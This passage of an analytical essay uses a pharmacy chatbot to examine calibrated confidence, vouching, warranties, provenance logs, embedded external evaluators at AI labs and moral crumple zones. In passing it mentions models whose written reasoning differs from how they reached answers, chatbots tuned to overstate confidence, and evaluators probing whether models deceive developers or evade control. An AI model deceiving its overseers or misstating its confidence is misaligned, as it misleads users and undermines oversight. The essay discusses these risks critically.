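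Expressing confidence in words adds a further problem. According to Pozzi and Mazzarella, people consistently rank "certain" above "sure", and "sure" above "think" and "suppose". But people who agree on the ranking can still attach different probabilities to the same word. If one customer takes "fairly sure" to mean 60% and another takes it to mean 90%, a chatbot that uses it for answers with a 75% chance of being right will make the first too doubtful and the second too trusting.

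*Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) tested how well models express likelihood and uncertainty in ordinary language. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for calibration on likelihood, but most other models did poorly, and no model scored above 0.40 on uncertainty. Percentages avoid some of these problems, but only if customers read them.

### Confidence without stakes

A chatbot's "95%" can be informative if training has tied it closely to accuracy, even though the chatbot has no reputation at risk, as a pharmacist does when giving an unqualified answer. A reliabilist will accept that tie to accuracy as sufficient.

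But the company controls the training, and it may find that customers prefer a chatbot that sounds sure. *Own and others' confidence in social information use* warns that people who rely on others' confidence are vulnerable to anyone who fakes it, such as an influencer selling a sponsored product. A pharmacy chain could have a similar motive to make its chatbot sound sure, since it also sells products.

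A single customer is unlikely to notice that a chatbot overstates its confidence. One false answer given at 95% confidence doesn't show that the chatbot is overconfident, because a calibrated source gets one in twenty of those wrong. If a chatbot states 98% confidence and is right 82% of the time, there is still a 14% chance that ten answers in a row will all be right. A tester who checks 100 of these answers will find about 18 mistakes instead of the two expected at 98%, so the company has a reason to keep its confidence figures accurate if somebody tests them and publishes the results.

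Stated confidence can also weaken a listener's right to complain. A speaker who says "I suppose" commits to less than one who makes a flat claim. If the chatbot had given the paracetamol dose with a stated confidence of 90%, the pharmacy chain could have told the customer that she knew there was a one in ten chance of a mistake.

The customer won't necessarily form truer beliefs by listening to someone with more to lose. Suppose a pharmacist is right about 90 questions in 100 and says he is certain every time. A chatbot is right about only 85, but it states 95% confidence in 80 of its answers, of which 76 are right, and 45% confidence in the other 20, of which nine are right. If the customer looks up the 20 doubtful answers in a reliable reference book, four mistakes remain. If she looks up 20 of the pharmacist's answers, she has to choose them at random because he sounds equally certain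 about all of them, and about eight of his ten mistakes remain.

The pharmacist's accountability does little to close this gap, because he doubts none of his answers and so sees no reason to check them. Someone who only wants to know the right dose is better off relying on the chatbot, even though it is less accurate and faces no penalty for errors.

The example assumes that she has a reference book and is willing to use it. The participants in the study by Steyvers and colleagues had no such book. Well-matched hedges made them better at judging which answers were probably wrong, but their own answers were no more accurate, because they didn't know enough to replace the model's. The pharmacy chain could solve this by sending the 20 doubtful answers to a pharmacist before the customer saw them. If he got 18 right, six mistakes would remain in the 100 answers, fewer than either he or the chatbot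 would have made alone.

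## Vouching by people and institutions

A pharmacist who reviews a chatbot's doubtful answers before customers see them catches mistakes and also vouches for the answers he approves. Vouching means accepting responsibility for a claim or a source that is not one's own. If he approves a wrong dose, the customer can complain to him. The chatbot's good record or calibrated confidence would not give the customer anyone to complain to.

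### Speaking through a machine

A company could go further than vouching for a chatbot and treat its sentences as the company's own. When a press secretary announces a policy, the government makes the assertion through her, which philosophers call proxy assertion. Butlin and Viebahn deny that current chatbots can assert anything themselves, but accept that people can use them to generate proxy assertions.

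If a staff pharmacist writes "No more than eight tablets in 24 hours" and the chatbot displays this whenever anyone asks about paracetamol, the pharmacy chain has plainly asserted it. It is less clear whether the chain has asserted a sentence that nobody there has read. Companies do authorise people to speak for them without approving every word, as the chain does with its pharmacists. But the chain relies on a pharmacist to say "I'd have to check" when she doesn't know the answer, and a chatbot may not recognise when it doesn't know.

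A chain that adopts whatever its chatbot writes therefore commits itself to statements before knowing what they are, so those statements are no evidence of what the chain believed. The chain owes the customer a correction and perhaps compensation, but she still has no sincere speaker behind the advice, because nobody at the chain ever thought that two tablets every three hours was safe.

### Who may vouch for a machine

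Sparrow and Flenady argue that when a person vouches for a machine, its output becomes a commitment that the person may have to defend, and other people can then rely on it. They think this happens so routinely that we overlook it. On their account, someone who trusts a blood pressure monitor is really trusting the people who made and tested it.

Someone who vouches for a machine's answer can't respond to a challenge by referring it back to the machine. Suppose the customer asks the staff pharmacist why he approved the dose, and he replies that the chatbot gave it. Sparrow and Flenady, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell, would call this an exculpation rather than a justification. It may explain why she shouldn't blame him, but it gives her no reason to think the dose is right. To justify the dose, he would have to explain why he considers the chatbot reliable.

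Someone who vouches for a chatbot doesn't need to know how it works inside. Sparrow and Flenady think it may be enough that the person has watched it perform well over time and that their peers respect their judgment. Membership of a professional body can help to establish this. The wider community decides whether the person is entitled to vouch, and it can later reverse that decision, much as judges can overturn a precedent.

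Sparrow and Flenady also want people who may rely on a system to be able to assess how others use it. Their example is software that predicts crime. An expert can testify that it works reliably, but that doesn't settle whether the police should use it to justify arrests in a minority community they have long over-policed.

Sparrow and Flenady admit that their proposal is somewhat circular, since a voucher's standing depends partly on reasons he himself gives. Goldman's novice therefore faces a familiar problem, because she now has to choose between vouchers instead of chatbots. This choice is usually easier, since vouchers have registrations, colleagues and careers.

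A reliabilist could object that if the pharmacist vouches for the chatbot because he has watched it perform well, its track record alone justifies the customer's belief, and he merely reports that record. As far as the customer's belief goes, this is largely right. But someone has to update the record when the provider replaces the model, and a pharmacist who has staked his reputation on the old model has a reason to test the new one and to withdraw his endorsement if it does worse.

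### One answer or the whole system

The staff pharmacist could vouch for one answer ("eight tablets a day is right") or for the system ("this chatbot is reliable on common medicines"). If the chatbot is wrong once in 1,000 answers, the claim about the system may be true even though this customer got the wrong dose. She then has no reason to blame him for that claim, unless he exaggerated the chatbot's accuracy or ignored a fault he should have noticed. If he had vouched for her particular answer, he would have been wrong.

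Vouching for every answer takes a lot of staff time. Suppose customers ask 10,000 questions a day and a pharmacist needs two minutes to check each answer. One pharmacist can check 240 answers in an eight-hour day, so the chain would need 42 pharmacists, who could answer the questions themselves instead. If the chatbot forwards only the 2% of answers it rates least confident, one pharmacist can check all 200. But nobody has vouched individually for the other 9,800, which would include the wrong answer about paracetamol if the chatbot had given it a high confidence rating.

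### Answering for a text as its author

Douglas Portmore, editor-in-chief of the philosophy journal *Ethics*, proposed initial guidelines on AI use in an editorial quoted in Daily Nous' *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*. He gave them as his own opinions, ahead of any official policy. He says that AI tools can't be authors or co-authors because authors must be able to take moral and legal responsibility for a submission. In his view, authors who publish a model's text must answer for all its assertions and arguments and for the sources they acknowledge or fail to acknowledge, not only for having used the tool.

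Such an article has a named person who must defend it, who can retract it, and whose reputation will suffer if it is bad. Portmore's rule can't ensure sincerity, because an author may sign an argument she hasn't thought about hard enough to believe.

Portmore also wants authors to disclose how they used AI and to put any text they borrow from it in quotation marks. The philosopher Brian Weatherson objected in the comments that graduate students don't put quotation marks around a phrase their adviser suggested. Another commenter thought the guidelines too lax because they seem to let an author have AI write her replies to objections, when defending a thesis is supposed to be her own work. Both objections are mostly about credit. Even if Weatherson is right about the quotation marks, the author is still accountable for the borrowed text.

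### Warranties and indemnities

Companies can also vouch by contract. A warranty is a promise that something is true, and an indemnity is a promise to cover someone else's losses. Microsoft, Google and OpenAI have offered business customers indemnities against copyright claims over what their models produce. These indemnities don't protect a pharmacy customer from a wrong dose, and providers' standard terms generally disclaim any warranty that the output is accurate.

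Customers could infer from a voluntary warranty how accurate a company expects its chatbot to be, which they can't infer from liability imposed by a court. Suppose the pharmacy chain promises £50 to anyone who gets a wrong dose from its chatbot, and the promise attracts enough business to be worth 5p per answer. If everyone who got a wrong dose claimed, the promise would be profitable only if fewer than one answer in 1,000 was wrong. A customer who knew these figures could infer that the chain expected an error rate below that. If only one in 20 claimed, the promise would be profitable at error rates of up to 2%, so she could infer much less.

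Such a warranty comes close to what defenders of the assurance view look for, because the chain has freely given her the right to complain. An indemnity from the provider to the chain does less for her. It helps if the chain couldn't otherwise pay, but it could also make the chain less careful, since the provider would be paying for its mistakes.

### Citations and provenance

A chatbot can direct the user to someone who already answers for a claim. In his guidelines, Portmore says that authors who get an objection from ChatGPT should ideally find and cite the original source themselves. He compares citing ChatGPT to citing a colleague who merely told you about an objection that John Rawls had raised. Similarly, a link to the leaflet would direct the chatbot's customer to a manufacturer that must answer for what the leaflet says.

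A source can vouch for a model's claim only if the source makes that claim. The pages linked from Google's overview of the Munich publishers didn't make the claims in the overview. People also have to read the source correctly, and the physicians who used CORA didn't always do so.

Marchal and colleagues propose that, to make its conclusions falsifiable, an AI agent should be able to produce more than links. It should have an audit trail showing which tools and evidence it used, how it weighed conflicting evidence, and when its conclusion would no longer hold. For paracetamol, that might include the reference table it consulted and a warning that the usual limit may not apply to someone with liver disease. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning current models write out can be plausible but differ from how they reached the answer. An audit trail with this flaw would make a wrong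 dose more convincing.

They also propose ways to record provenance, meaning where a claim came from and who authorised it. Each agent would carry a hard-to-forge credential naming its owner or developer and its model version. Cryptographic signatures would record each step as agents passed information along, and the agents would log their exchanges in a standard format. If two agents disagreed, a third could examine the logs and settle the dispute.

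A credential that names the model version would solve one problem with reputation, because customers could attribute a bad answer to the model that produced it even after the product had switched models. The logs would also help the chain find everyone who got the wrong dose. But a signature proves only where a sentence came from, so a correctly signed answer can still recommend an overdose. An adjudicating agent has no more to lose than the agents it judges, and may share their mistakes. Marchal and colleagues recognise that redress needs institutions as well as software, and suggest public processes for retracting demonstrably false outputs. They also warn that records of who wrote what could be used for surveillance.

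### Outside evaluators

Few customers could check a log, so they might rely on an organisation that can. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that evaluators need to work inside AI companies, because evaluators who see only the finished model can't catch earlier problems or flaws in the company's procedures. A tester with access only to the pharmacy chain's chatbot could count the wrong doses it gives but wouldn't discover that nobody reads the complaints.

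Two companies started programmes of this kind in late 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) describes giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's assessors.

The terms for assessors differ considerably. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports Anthropic's terms. OpenAI's terms vary by assessor. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out one agreement, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's summary of another.

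| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams | Depends on the assessment; Transluce gets a handful of models and selected evaluations for six weeks |
| **Redaction** | Anthropic can require it within predefined categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but in Apollo's case not just because a finding is unfavourable |
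| **Publication** | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Assessors publish, but Transluce can't report results on internal-only models, and Apollo can use what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

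Broad access doesn't guarantee that the public will see the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions. This right to disclose redactions is valuable, and Apollo and Transluce have similar rights at OpenAI. But readers who can't see the evidence still have to rely on testimony about what it supports, although this testimony comes from people with a reputation to lose.

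METR has shown some willingness to criticise. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of its models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate to establish this. It also noted that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. Companies don't always use their formal rights over a review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a later report for METR under older terms that allowed Anthropic to veto the whole review, but Anthropic redacted nothing.

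An evaluator's independence also depends on who pays, as it does for Goldman's expert witnesses. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and must approve the staff Transluce sends.

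These evaluators mostly investigate whether models deceive their developers or evade control, not whether the models get doses right. They make companies more answerable to the public and to regulators, but they owe nothing to a customer who gets the wrong dose. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that evaluators "do not reduce our accountability" and that it remains responsible for the safety of its models.

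### The voucher who cannot check

All of these arrangements depend on someone being able to tell when the model is wrong. Sparrow and Flenady worry that we will hold people responsible for outputs they had no way to verify. They note that letting AI choose military targets would be no less troubling if the AI only listed the targets and people routinely attacked them.

Lawyers can usually check what an AI tool gives them. In *Al-Haroun v Qatar National Bank* (2025), a London court referred a solicitor to his regulator after his side cited 45 cases, 18 of which did not exist. He had relied on research his client did with AI tools. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 because 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. He had used ChatGPT to improve his draft and had not read the result before filing it. It is fair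 to blame these lawyers, because checking whether a case exists takes a few minutes.

Courts have punished lawyers for invented citations since 2023, and lawyers still file them. But more lawyers now use AI tools, and nobody knows how many would have filed unchecked text without the threat of a fine, so it is hard to say whether the punishment is useful.

Doctors who sign a model's text often have a harder time checking it. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to simulated patient messages, and planted errors in four of the drafts. The physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors and sent more than a third of the flawed drafts without editing them. To catch such an error, a physician has to notice that something is wrong in a fluent paragraph rather than look up a case number, and most of the other paragraphs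 she reads are fine.

Suppose the staff pharmacist signs 240 answers a day, the chatbot is wrong once in 1,000, and he catches a third of its errors, as those physicians did. In a year of 225 working days he signs 54,000 answers, of which 54 are wrong, and he misses 36. His customers may be getting better advice than they got at the counter, yet he faces up to 36 complaints over answers he didn't write. If the chain allows him two minutes per answer and he can't do better in that time, blaming him is unfair.

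Blaming the pharmacist could also do harm. The chain decides how long he gets to review answers, which ones he sees and whether the chatbot stays online. If his signature lets the chain treat each error as his failure, it has less reason to change any of these. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. English law protects the customer to some extent, because employers usually have to pay for their employees' negligence, but the regulator could still discipline him.

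It is fair to blame someone who vouches for a model's answer only if they had the time and information to check it and the authority to reject it. Without these, their signature gives the customer someone to complain to, but little reason to believe the dose the model recommended.

Even a person who can check what they vouch for may later lose that skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall, and spotting growths is a different task from reading text.

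The pharmacy chain could guard against this by adding answers it knows are wrong to the pharmacist's queue, as airports project images of weapons onto baggage scans to keep screeners alert. The share he caught would show whether he was still checking and how much a customer should rely on his signature.
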